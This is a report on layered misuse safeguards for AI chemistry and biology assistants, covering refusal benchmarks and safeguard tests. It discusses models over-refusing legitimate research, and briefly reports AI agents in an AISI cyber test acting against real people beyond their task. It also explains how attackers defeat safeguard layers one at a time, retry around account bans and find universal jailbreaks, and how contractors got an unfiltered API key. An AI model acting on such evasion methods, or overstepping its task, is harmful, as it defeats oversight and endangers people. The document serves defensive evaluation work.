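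Governments are already involved to some extent. Anthropic is working with the US government on access for life scientists. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations after the government lifted export controls and approved the change. Government involvement can make such decisions more accountable, but a US agency may give little weight to the interests of a toxicologist in Brazil.

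Whoever decides, applicants need to know the criteria and the reason for a refusal, and they should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. A mistaken refusal might keep a toxicologist from using the best available model for a year. Appeals could also help the developer, because an applicant who explains why an ordinary pesticide study looked alarming gives the next reviewer an example to use.

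## How much protection the layers give together

When a developer approves a toxicologist for trusted access, it switches off the classifier for certain subjects. The toxicologist's requests still go to a model with refusal training, and the developer still monitors the account. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Nobody knows how to build a perfect safeguard for a chemistry assistant, and adding another imperfect one is often easier than greatly improving an existing one.

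The nuclear industry relied on this idea long before AI developers did. Its best-known illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard causes an accident only if it passes through a hole in every slice, so a stack can stop nearly every hazard even though each slice has many holes. Reason added that real holes open, close and move. Some begin as decisions by designers or managers that do no harm until something else goes wrong, perhaps years later.

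In an industrial accident, the holes in the safety layers mostly line up by chance, but an AI developer also faces people who look for them. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, showed that attackers can defeat a layered system one layer at a time. The researchers attacked a system they had built from open-weight models, so their results do not measure how well any commercial product would resist such attacks.

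### A million requests

Suppose a chemistry assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its refusal training misses 30% of the harmful requests, its classifier misses 10%, and a check on each user's account and history misses 50%. These figures are invented.

If the safeguards fail independently, a miss by one has no bearing on whether the others miss too. The number of harmful requests that get through is then

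100 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5

But the failures might coincide as far as possible. The classifier misses ten requests, and the other two safeguards might miss the same ten. Then the number that get through is

100 × min(0.3, 0.1, 0.5) = 10

In that case, the system stops no more than the classifier would alone. Halving the refusal training's miss rate from 30% to 15% might not help, because the training could still miss those ten.

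The three miss rates are the same in both calculations, so a developer that measures each safeguard separately cannot tell which result to expect. It needs to know how well each one does on the requests that got past the others:

P(all miss) = P(refusal training misses) × P(classifier misses, if refusal training missed) × P(account check misses, if both missed)

For example, the classifier might miss 20% of the requests that got past the refusal training, instead of its usual 10%, because those requests are harder to detect. If the account check then missed 80% of what remained, about five harmful requests would get through.

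Each safeguard also blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose the false-positive rates are 1% for the refusal training, 0.5% for the classifier and 0.1% for the account check. A legitimate request succeeds only if all three let it through, so with independent errors the number blocked is

999,900 × [1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999)] ≈ 15,900

| | Errors independent | Errors coincide as far as possible |
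|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get through | 1.5 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 15,900 | about 10,000 |

If the layers' errors are independent, the system blocks about 160 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. If the errors coincide, it blocks fewer legitimate requests in total, but most of those may come from the same people. For example, if a toxicologist's vocabulary makes the model refuse, it will probably trigger the classifier as well.

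Extra safeguards also bring diminishing returns. The refusal training alone stops 70 harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 140 for each harmful request stopped. Suppose the developer adds a fourth safeguard that misses half of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones. Even if its errors are independent of the other safeguards' errors, it stops less than one more harmful request and blocks another 4,900 legitimate ones. The fourth safeguard is worthwhile only if missing a harmful request is at least 6,600 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one. A developer might accept that tradeoff for nerve agents, but probably not for questions about mildly toxic solvents.

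The developer could instead block a request only when at least two of the three safeguards flag it. If the safeguards' errors are independent, this rule would block only about 65 legitimate requests but let 20 harmful ones through. Two-stage classifiers work on a similar principle. Requiring two flags suits harms that are limited and common. For a rare catastrophe, a developer will probably prefer to act on any single flag and use fallback to reduce the burden on honest users.

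### Trying again

A 1.5% chance of success sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 tries has about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator closes the account at the third block, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then is 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4%. Closing accounts after repeated blocks therefore helps far more than most improvements to the safeguards themselves could.

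This calculation assumes that the attacker cannot open another account. With seventeen accounts, the attacker would get all 50 tries back. The people behind the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case returned within days of losing their accounts, so the rule's protection depends on how well the identity check keeps banned users from opening new accounts.

The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, but real ones are not. Someone who sends the same blocked request 50 times will probably get 50 blocks, while someone who learns from each failure may do better than 53%. A project that depends on eight different answers, rather than one, would take about 530 independent tries on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of the need for repeated tries, which is why developers worry about it more than about an occasional leak.

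Closing accounts after three blocks also affects honest users. At the false-positive rates above, a chemist who sends 200 legitimate requests has about a 62% chance of losing the account. The operator could count only blocks from the account check, which has the lowest false-positive rate. The chemist's risk would then fall to about 0.1%, while the attacker's chance of success would rise only from 4.4% to 8.5%. A toxicologist would run a higher risk than the average chemist under either rule, so a person should review each account before closing it.

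### Why safeguards fail together

Refusal training, an input check and an output check can all fail together because they all depend on the information in the conversation. If a chemist refers to a compound by a company code and never gives its structure, none of them can identify the compound.

Safeguards can also share gaps because of how they are trained. Developers use language models to write classifier examples and to judge answers during refusal training. If the same model does both jobs and fails to identify a purification step as dangerous, neither the classifier nor the refusal training will cover that step. This is why OpenAI trains models and classifiers separately, and why Anthropic pairs probes with external classifiers.

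Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, notes that many known jailbreaks "exploit overlapping weaknesses". Repairing one weakness may therefore stop attacks that nobody has discovered yet. But until the developer repairs it, many attackers can use it.

The clearest public example of safeguards failing together was caused by a misapplied setting, not an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so reviewers could not notice the problem. Many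 of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors had used weak checks.

Anthropic had classifiers, logs and vetting, but one setting disabled two of them and the third was poor. The only automatic protection left was whatever caution the models had learned in training. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that similar gaps had become more likely.

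This is the kind of dormant flaw that Reason described, and better classifiers would not have prevented it. Anthropic's February Risk Report had described regular tests that send identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud providers' platforms to check that all of them block the same content, but it did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. An operator should list every route to its model, including test accounts and staff tools, and test each one with a request that should be blocked.

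Operators also need to decide whether the system should return an error or answer anyway when a safeguard such as the classifier stops working. Anthropic regards a period of unfiltered answers as worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. For a laboratory assistant, an error is usually the better choice. If the compound screen is offline, blocking the reactor from starting delays an experiment, but letting it start means running without that safeguard and without anyone being alerted.

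### What makes safeguards different

Two safeguards are most likely to fail independently if they rely on different facts. In chemistry, the most useful facts outside the conversation are the user's identity and history, and data about the compound.

An identity check does not depend on how the user words a request. Someone who disguises a synthesis question as homework may fool both the model and the classifier, but will still have no verified employer. Compound data works similarly. *ChemGuard-MS* holds any request whose structure its software cannot read, so a request with an unexplained company code goes to review instead of being answered. A user's request history can reveal a project split into harmless-looking pieces, and rewording each piece does little to hide the pattern.

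Each of these can fail too. An attacker may have a stolen account, a new compound may not resemble anything on a list, and a first-time user has no history. But the same trick seldom defeats all of them, and that matters more than how good each one is. In the example with a million requests, suppose the refusal training and the classifier miss the same ten harmful requests because both read the same text. The account check is the weakest of the three safeguards, but it relies on something other than that text. If it fails independently of the other two, it stops five of the ten.

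The layers can also rely on information from different companies. If a single provider runs the model, the classifier and the logs, one mistake can disable them all, as Anthropic found. A chemical supplier's customer checks and a storeroom's stock limits would still work after such a mistake.

### Anthropic's argument that its safeguards were enough

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) was an early published attempt to argue that a developer's safeguards were good enough when combined. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

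Anthropic's policy required it to make such models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon, without guaranteeing that every path was blocked. After consulting outside experts, it assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that kept working and did not make the model much less capable.

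Anthropic argued that refusal training and classifiers would make such a jailbreak hard to find. If someone found one anyway, Anthropic expected to learn about it through rewards for outside testers, monitoring, or firms that search criminal forums, and then fix it. Anthropic also considered other routes, such as stolen model weights and abuse of a trusted user's exemption, and judged them unlikely.

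Anthropic challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Getting one answer was therefore a poor predictor of getting sustained help. The answers also tended to be less detailed than those of an unprotected model, though partly because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

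These results support the argument less than they seem to, because the best chemistry evidence came from a system that Anthropic did not deploy. The classifiers it went on to deploy were smaller and aimed to block fewer legitimate requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to bypass. Its automated tests of these newer classifiers focused on biology.

Anthropic also tested how well it could repair weaknesses. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of an earlier exercise, then tested it on attacks from the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took less than an hour, though putting one into use could take days. The share of advanced biology questions wrongly blocked also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Repeated repairs like this could slowly make the model less useful to scientists unless the developer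 also adds new examples of harmless questions.

Anthropic concluded that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. Companies rarely commit to a figure like this, and outsiders could later compare it with events. But that rate could still mean three to six days a month, and someone with a long project could save up questions and ask them all when a jailbreak appeared. Intermittent access would most hinder an attacker who has to try each reply in the laboratory before returning with the next problem. Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection against people who needed only brief help.

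By February 2026, the prediction looked pessimistic in one respect, because Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak in the nine months since launch. Other parts of the plan had gone less well. Anthropic had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found privately. Offline monitoring, the slower analysis of past conversations, was one of four layers in the plan Anthropic announced in October 2024, but the company had since given it less priority because the results were not useful enough. It seems to have changed its mind about monitoring again, as it introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026.

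The contractor platforms had no working classifiers throughout this period. The 2025 argument covered attackers who stole the weights or abused an exemption, but not contractors on a platform that Anthropic had forgotten to protect. An omission like this can make such an argument wrong even if its treatment of every listed danger is reasonable. In August, Anthropic revised its February estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

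The evidence about how long a jailbreak takes to find is also becoming outdated. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with participants in its reward programme on questions about biology. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before others do, but the 50 hours that human testers needed in 2025 is now a poor guide to how long a well-equipped attacker would need.

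### What replaced the 2025 report

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, now include what was in a separate safeguards report. Each one covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and must discuss changes since the last. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer builds its recommendations around numbered safety levels. It asks developers for a strong argument that use of their models or theft of the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3.

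Repeated reports suit safeguards that change every few months, and the August correction shows that a new report can expose an earlier mistake. But Anthropic judges its own argument. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument, and the policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the power to demand an outside review of the reports and had not used it.

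A chemical company should also check what kind of harm a low rating refers to. The February report gave priority to biological weapons that could cause a pandemic. Anthropic thought it would probably take many chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. That priority is sensible for a developer concerned with catastrophes. However, it means a low rating gives little information about the risk that someone uses the model to poison a few people, or that an automated reactor injures a technician, so an operator has to assess those risks itself.

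### Does safety belong to the model?

Choosing how many safeguards to use doesn't settle where to put the most effort. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse must lie mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to harmful websites. The email may look like an ordinary urgent message from a business. The harmful part is the website, which is not shown to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

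The toxicity ranking is an example of this problem in chemistry. A drug designer and a poisoner would want the same list, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about requests like this.

Safety engineers have long taken a similar view of other machines. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that engineers assess a self-driving car in the setting where people will use it, including road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this downstream safety. Most safety work on large AI models is upstream, dealing with what a model might do in any setting. The operator of an AI laboratory assistant particularly needs downstream work because the developer has never seen the laboratory.

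Moving a safeguard outside the model does not by itself solve the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor identify, because a classifier that reads only the conversation lacks the same facts the model does. They warned that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic came close to doing this with a classifier when it launched Claude Fable 5.

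Their preferred defences do use other information. They point out that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than each query as it arrives, and that an actual attack can sometimes show an analyst what the user intended. Evidence from an attack is useful against a disinformation campaign, which a company can interrupt after it has begun, but it comes too late for a chemical weapon, where the aim is to prevent the attack.

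Newer evidence also weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They argued in 2024 that the information a bioterrorist would want was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. In a trial that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unrestricted version of the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that all the plans contained critical failures, and that planning a weapon is not the same as making one. Even so, the model more than doubled the average score, so it offered more than convenient access to what is already online.

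In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The practical argument for safeguards in the model is that refusal training still protects a product if a careless or absent operator adds no safeguards.

When the developer hosts the model, it can run its own classifiers on every request, whatever the operator does, so an operator's carelessness alone does not prove that the safeguard has to be in the weights. But the developer can be careless too, as Anthropic was with its contractor platforms. The case for putting the safeguard in the weights is much stronger when users can download them and run the model themselves. Even then, further training can remove the refusals, so they mainly stop users who do not look for an altered copy.

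Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. Step-by-step help with a nerve agent on a public chatbot is close to that category, so the model should refuse such requests even where there is no other safeguard. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) suggests that a model with better-trained behaviour may need fewer restrictions on access, which seems right for these requests. The same reasoning does not apply to the toxicologist's ranking, because a better-behaved model still cannot check where the toxicologist works.

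## Testing the whole system and each layer in it

When a chemistry assistant refuses a toxicologist's question, the cause could be the model's training, the developer's classifier, the operator's instructions or an outdated account setting. Each of these needs a different fix, often by a different company. A test that only counts refusals can't show which layer to fix.

### A test procedure

1. Chemists and safety specialists write the requests and agree on the right outcome for each before they see any answers. Some requests should get an answer for everyone, some only for verified users, and some for nobody.
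2. The tester sends the requests through the finished product, with its usual instructions, documents and tools. Each request goes in several times, because the same model can answer once and refuse the next time.
3. For every request, the tester records what happened: an answer, a block by the developer's service, a refusal by the model, a fallback to a weaker model, a rejected tool call or a technical failure.
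4. Where the developer permits it, the tester switches off one layer at a time and repeats the test.
5. The tester runs the full set from an ordinary account and again from a verified one.
6. The operator repeats the test whenever anyone changes the model, the classifier, the instructions or the tools.

The fourth step needs an isolated copy of the product, with a simulated reactor and a dummy supplier, because even professional testers have had accidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they run.

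The number of requests in a test limits how low an error rate it can confirm. If none of *n* different requests goes wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A test with no false positives on 300 everyday chemistry questions therefore rules out a false-positive rate much above 1%. Confirming a rate as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its classifiers would take about 6,000 different questions. Repeating the same 300 questions twenty times would not be enough, because a classifier that wrongly flags a question once will probably flag it again.

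The wording of test requests can help show why a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, only the target protein changes. The first is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a dangerous germ, and the third is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated organism. If a model refuses only the third request, the target is the likely reason. A chemistry version could use the same scale-up question for a food additive, a pesticide ingredient and a Schedule 2 precursor.

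Nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of these requests, but the refusal rate alone was a poor guide to their judgement. A better measure is Youden's *J*:

*J* = *H* − *F*

Here *H* is the share of dual-use requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of benign requests that it refuses. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. These figures depend on the benchmark's labels. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be an antidote, so refusing to design one is not always right.

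### Why a developer-interface score may not describe the product

Most published tests use a developer's programming interface, or API, because software can submit thousands of requests through it. The company's app may add its own instructions, web search and notes from earlier chats, and it can handle flagged requests differently. For example, when Claude Fable 5 launched, an API test could have recorded a refusal for a request that an older model answered in the app.

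A small change in instructions can alter the result. Weidener and colleagues used a two-sentence instruction for their main test, then tried four alternatives on five models. Refusal rates varied with the wording by less than 7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, and by between 27 and 87 points for the three models from other companies. Weidener and colleagues think the Anthropic models varied less because their refusals come mostly from the service around the model. Of those refusals, 99.8% had the same recorded reason, which suggests a standard response instead of a new judgement each time.

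An operator therefore can't assume that a published API score applies to its own product. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on each major way they offer a model, since safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms. It also notes that current tests concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring.

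Unofficial routes need testing too. The Next Web describes a second failure on the contractor platforms that Anthropic had left without classifiers. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifier blocking requests. Tests of the public API would not have revealed this gap, even with a perfect score.

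### BioTIER and its moving scores

The most detailed public comparison of both kinds of error covers biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents a benchmark of 542 prompts. The team works at SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one through three rounds of review.

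| Tier | Prompts | Intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse for everyone, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Answer for verified researchers only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer for everyone |

The experts varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts, and left the organism's name out of some, so that a model could not score well just by reacting to alarming words. Many of the prompts in the third tier are harmless questions about risky subjects, such as biosafety or the history of bioweapons.

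The team tested 52 models from ten developers through their APIs, asking each question ten times, with no tools and no follow-up. They combined the first two tiers into one score for refusing and used the third as the score for answering. They retested four of the models on 2 July.

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, July | Allowed prompts answered, first run |
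|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of restricted prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of allowed ones. Its mistakes on allowed prompts were mostly in the subjects closest to the boundary. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had the highest refusal rate on restricted prompts (47.1%), followed by its smaller version and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 (33.4%). Mistral's models refused about 10% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. The developer does not reliably predict a model's refusal rate, since Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%.

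The averages also hid a large gap in one subject, which the team kept secret. Prompts on that subject made up 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four most cautious models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. An operator should therefore look at results by subject as well as in total.

What counts as a good refusal score also depends on who is asking. On a verified researcher's account, a system that followed the intended policy exactly would refuse the 249 prompts in the first tier and answer the 149 in the second, for a refusal score of 249/398, or about 63%. On a public account, the same score would mean that more than a third of restricted requests got through.

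The grading ignores some differences a chemist would care about. A wrong answer still counts as an answer, and general information in place of what the user asked for counts as a refusal, so a useful safe completion gets the same mark as a flat "no". The benchmark also omits attempts to get around safeguards, which can succeed against a model that refuses every direct request.

The July results show why a test needs repeating. Three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks, under the same names and with the same prompts and grading. Almost none of Gemini's refusals came from API blocks in the first run, but almost all did in July. Google had probably added or tightened a control around the model. A tester who recorded only the total might have concluded that Google had retrained the model.

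SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the allowed prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, an increase of about 28 of the 144 prompts. It continued to refuse about 99% of restricted prompts. Grok 4.7's refusals of restricted prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. In both cases the number of API blocks had changed, so the cause was probably a deployment-level control.

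Opus 5.5's new score is a clear improvement for biologists, and the stable refusal score provides evidence that was missing when Anthropic announced its 85% cut in fallbacks in August. Together, the scores still don't prove that the classifier became better at telling requests apart. If the restricted prompts all scored far above the threshold, Anthropic could have got the same result by raising the threshold. Testing harder prompts near the boundary would show whether the classifier itself improved.

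Grok 4.7 still had the higher Youden's *J* in November, at roughly 0.78 against 0.56 for Opus 5.5. But *J* gives equal weight to answering restricted prompts and refusing ordinary ones. Grok answered about one restricted prompt in five and Opus about one in a hundred, so a developer that fears a catastrophe would prefer Opus's results. A biologist with an ordinary question would prefer Grok's, because Grok refused fewer ordinary prompts.

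### BioSecBench-Refusal and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the danger is hidden in a file, whereas BioTIER's prompts state what the user wants. The researchers, from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio, had 14 experts write 107 tasks for AI agents. The 61 routine tasks came from published research. One, which resembles work on antivenoms, is to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin. The 46 "red-team" tasks were fictional and looked ordinary until someone analysed the attached data. One asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the sequence file reveals that it is toxic.

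The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three runs per task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations, so the systems that caught more hazards were mostly those that also refused more routine tasks.

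The researchers think the safeguards were reacting to particular words. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen", while the experts had written the dangerous tasks to avoid them. The two sets therefore differ in vocabulary as well as danger, which makes the comparison rather harsh. The results are good evidence that the safeguards missed hazards hidden in files, but they don't show that providers would block ordinary research more often than an openly dangerous request.

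Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the task reached the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of all routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%, or about one in fifteen of the tasks that reached it. These figures don't show what the model would have done with the blocked tasks.

When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5–19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and so is the sample, because the filters still blocked so many tasks. More encouragingly, LatchBio later found that an updated version of Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that scored above 50% both at refusing hidden hazards and at answering routine tasks. It did this by examining the files, and nearly all its refusals came from the model itself. Earlier versions under the same name had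 done worse.

The benchmark can distinguish a provider's block from a model's refusal, but it can't identify which safeguard caused the block. LatchBio notes that a probe, an input classifier and an output classifier would all look the same from outside, so it tested open-source classifiers on their own. Only the provider can say which part of a closed system fired, and an operator should ask for that information in its logs.

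Technical failures need their own category. About 10% of BioSecBench runs produced nothing usable, and BioSecBench counted them as not blocked. BioTIER counted an empty reply with no visible reasoning as a refusal. A failed connection could therefore make the same system look permissive on one benchmark and cautious on the other.

### What a chemistry version would need

Both benchmarks test biology, so a chemical company can't use them to estimate how often an assistant will obstruct its staff or miss a dangerous request. For chemistry, DualChem covers ambiguous questions, and Gray Swan has tested 54 models against deliberate attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Neither provides a set of everyday chemistry questions that a product should always answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemistry as one of its planned additions.

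A chemistry version could keep BioTIER's three tiers, but its prompts would need to vary the quantity and present compounds as common names, structures, company codes and spreadsheet entries. In some prompts, the hazard should come only from combining two materials that look harmless.

Questions in the allowed tier should come from many kinds of chemist. A test of mostly homework questions would have hidden how little Fable 5's August update helped toxicologists. Paint, pesticide and battery companies could each contribute a few hundred questions from their own records, with trade secrets removed.

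A chemistry test should also check whether answers are correct, since a wrong answer about laboratory safety may be more dangerous than a refusal. Chemists would have to do this grading, at least until an AI grader had matched their judgements on a large sample.

### Who tests from outside

Developers can switch their own safeguards on and off, but they have more of a stake in the results than outside testers, who usually have less access. For its pre-release assessments, SecureBio tries to get one version of the model as close as possible to the one people will use and another without safety filters or safety training. It publishes which versions it received, keeps some tasks secret, and gives developers only summary scores so that they can't tune a model to particular questions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

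Government institutes have had deeper access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company let AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, test several versions of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers received everything from an unprotected model to a fully protected one, so they could develop an attack on the weaker versions and then see which layer stopped it. They also saw the classifiers' scores, which let them distinguish a request that had barely got through from one that the classifier had missed completely.

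The government testers found a universal jailbreak that prompted Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. Anthropic also found that repeated testing over months exposed more complicated weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

AISI has tried to make such tests more systematic. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a step-by-step plan. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Test results need such an argument because a 2% failure rate could be acceptable for one product and far too high for another.

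Outside testing still depends largely on the developer's consent. Anthropic gave companies and government agencies early access to one powerful model, which SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes as an ad hoc success that relied on a single company's choice. The White House finalised a testing framework for advanced American models in August 2026, but it is voluntary and concerns hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

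Critics raised this problem after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. They thought Anthropic was probably right to conclude that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. But they objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside review of the chemical and biological assessment, although it had given outside groups a similar version of the model to examine for several other risks. A second opinion on chemistry would have been particularly useful because Anthropic had ratings from only three chemists. A year earlier, Anthropic had written that independent evaluation of safeguards was becoming more important.

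An outside reviewer with access to confidential material can reach a different conclusion from the developer. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public information to examine Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that argument. The review did not cover chemistry, but outside reviewers could examine a chemical assessment in the same way without publishing anything dangerous.

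### A worked test record

Suppose the bulk-chemicals company tests its process-chemistry platform before giving it to staff. The figures below are invented. Its chemists write 200 everyday requests that any employee should be able to make and 60 toxicity requests that only the verified toxicology team should be able to make. A specialist testing firm supplies 40 weapon-related requests that nobody should get help with. The firm keeps the wording and the answers to itself and gives the company only the counts. The developer agrees to switch off its classifier on an isolated copy of the platform.

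The testers first send the everyday requests through the full product from an ordinary account. They then repeat the test once without the classifier, once with the operator's long instructions cut to one neutral sentence, and once with both changes.

| Test of 200 everyday requests | Answered | Blocked by classifier | Declined by model | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 168 | 20 | 11 | 1 |
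| Classifier off | 184 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Short instructions | 176 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Classifier off and short instructions | 193 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The last row shows the training faults. The model declined seven harmless requests with no classifier running and no restrictive instructions, so the refusals must come from its weights. The company can report them to the developer or choose another model, but rewriting the instructions probably won't help much.

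Comparing the second and fourth rows identifies the scoping faults. With the classifier off, the model answered nine more requests when given the shorter instructions. One of the nine was about a spill, and the original instructions had told the model to discuss only production. The company can correct that instruction the same day.

The classifier blocked 20 harmless requests. With it switched off, the model answered 15 of them and declined the other five. Three of those refusals were training faults and two were scoping faults. Testing only the full product would have missed all five because the classifier blocked those requests. The single missing reply was a timeout, and the request worked every other time.

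The weapon-related requests show the opposite problem.

| Test of 40 weapon-related requests | Answered | Blocked by classifier | Declined by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 1 | 37 | 2 |
| Classifier off | 9 | 0 | 31 |

The full product let one request through, a failure the company must fix before launch. The second row shows eight more training faults that the classifier had masked, much as OpenAI's classifiers masked faults in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. These faults would become failures of the full product if the classifier went offline or a verified account had too broad an exemption.

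The testers therefore check the toxicology team's accounts separately. On an ordinary account, the classifier blocks 54 of the 60 toxicity requests, and the model declines four and answers two. On a verified account, the classifier blocks none, and the model declines 19 and answers 41. The exemption works, so the remaining refusals come from the model or the instructions. The testers can use the short-instructions test to find out which. If the classifier had still blocked 54, the likely fault would have been in the account settings. The testers also send the weapon-related requests from the verified account to confirm that the exemption covers only toxicity work.

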